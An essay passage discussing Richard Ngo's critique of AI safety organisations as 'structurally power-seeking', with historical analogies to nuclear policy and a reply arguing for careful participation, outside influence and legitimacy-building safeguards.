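DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all sought power over AI in order to handle it more carefully than others would. Richard Ngo criticised this way of thinking in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a personal essay he wrote while working at OpenAI. He argued that people concerned with AI safety are "structurally power-seeking", meaning that they tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour like-minded people for jobs, and try to keep research and models from being released. Ngo did not call them selfish, and he accepted that nobody can achieve anything without some power.

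Ngo objected that people resist those who gather power. Outsiders cannot check motives, and sincere and ambitious guardians often act alike, so outsiders judge them by their effect on the balance of power. His examples of resistance include attacks on billionaire donors and the growth of a movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggle for control of AI to get harder as more people realised what that control was worth, since some of them would be very good at winning such struggles.

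The history partly supports him. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with DeepMind, whose founders had also wanted to be careful. According to Hatz, one of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected American plans for international control of atomic energy because it saw them as a way to preserve American dominance. But the Defense Department's attack on Anthropic fits his view less well, since the company provoked it by keeping a limit.

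The reply to Ngo is that abstaining leaves power with others. Rotblat's departure did not slow the Manhattan Project. The German Greens could not have negotiated the closure of any reactor from outside the government. If careless companies will build advanced AI anyway, a careful one can at least invent precautions that others copy, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did after Anthropic published its first safety policy.

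Resistance makes joining a race harder to justify. The imaginary careful company whose arrival added 2 points of risk needed a better than 40 per cent chance of leading for joining to be worthwhile. If its bid for power also provoked another competitor to enter, adding one more point of risk, it would need a better than 60 per cent chance. Founders who ignore the reaction to their entry will therefore be too optimistic.

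An institution can also influence a technology without controlling it. The Union of Concerned Scientists never ran a reactor, but it helped force long public hearings on emergency cooling. The EFF won more against export controls in court than it had as a Washington insider. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report without building a competing model. But such outsiders need someone with legal power to listen, and the company has to let them see enough to find fault.

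Ngo recommended putting more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public and creating safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that people should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that leads them to control anyone who might spoil the plan. INPO, a good example of legitimacy, gained real power over American utilities without a backlash because the utilities had created it and were all subject to it.

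A commenter on the essay argued that legitimacy would not be enough in the United States, where almost any prominent issue becomes partisan. On that view, people who give up power to avoid a backlash may face one anyway. The objection applies less to safeguards that bind the careful party itself, such as the limits ICANN accepted in 2016, because these are useful even if nobody trusts that party.
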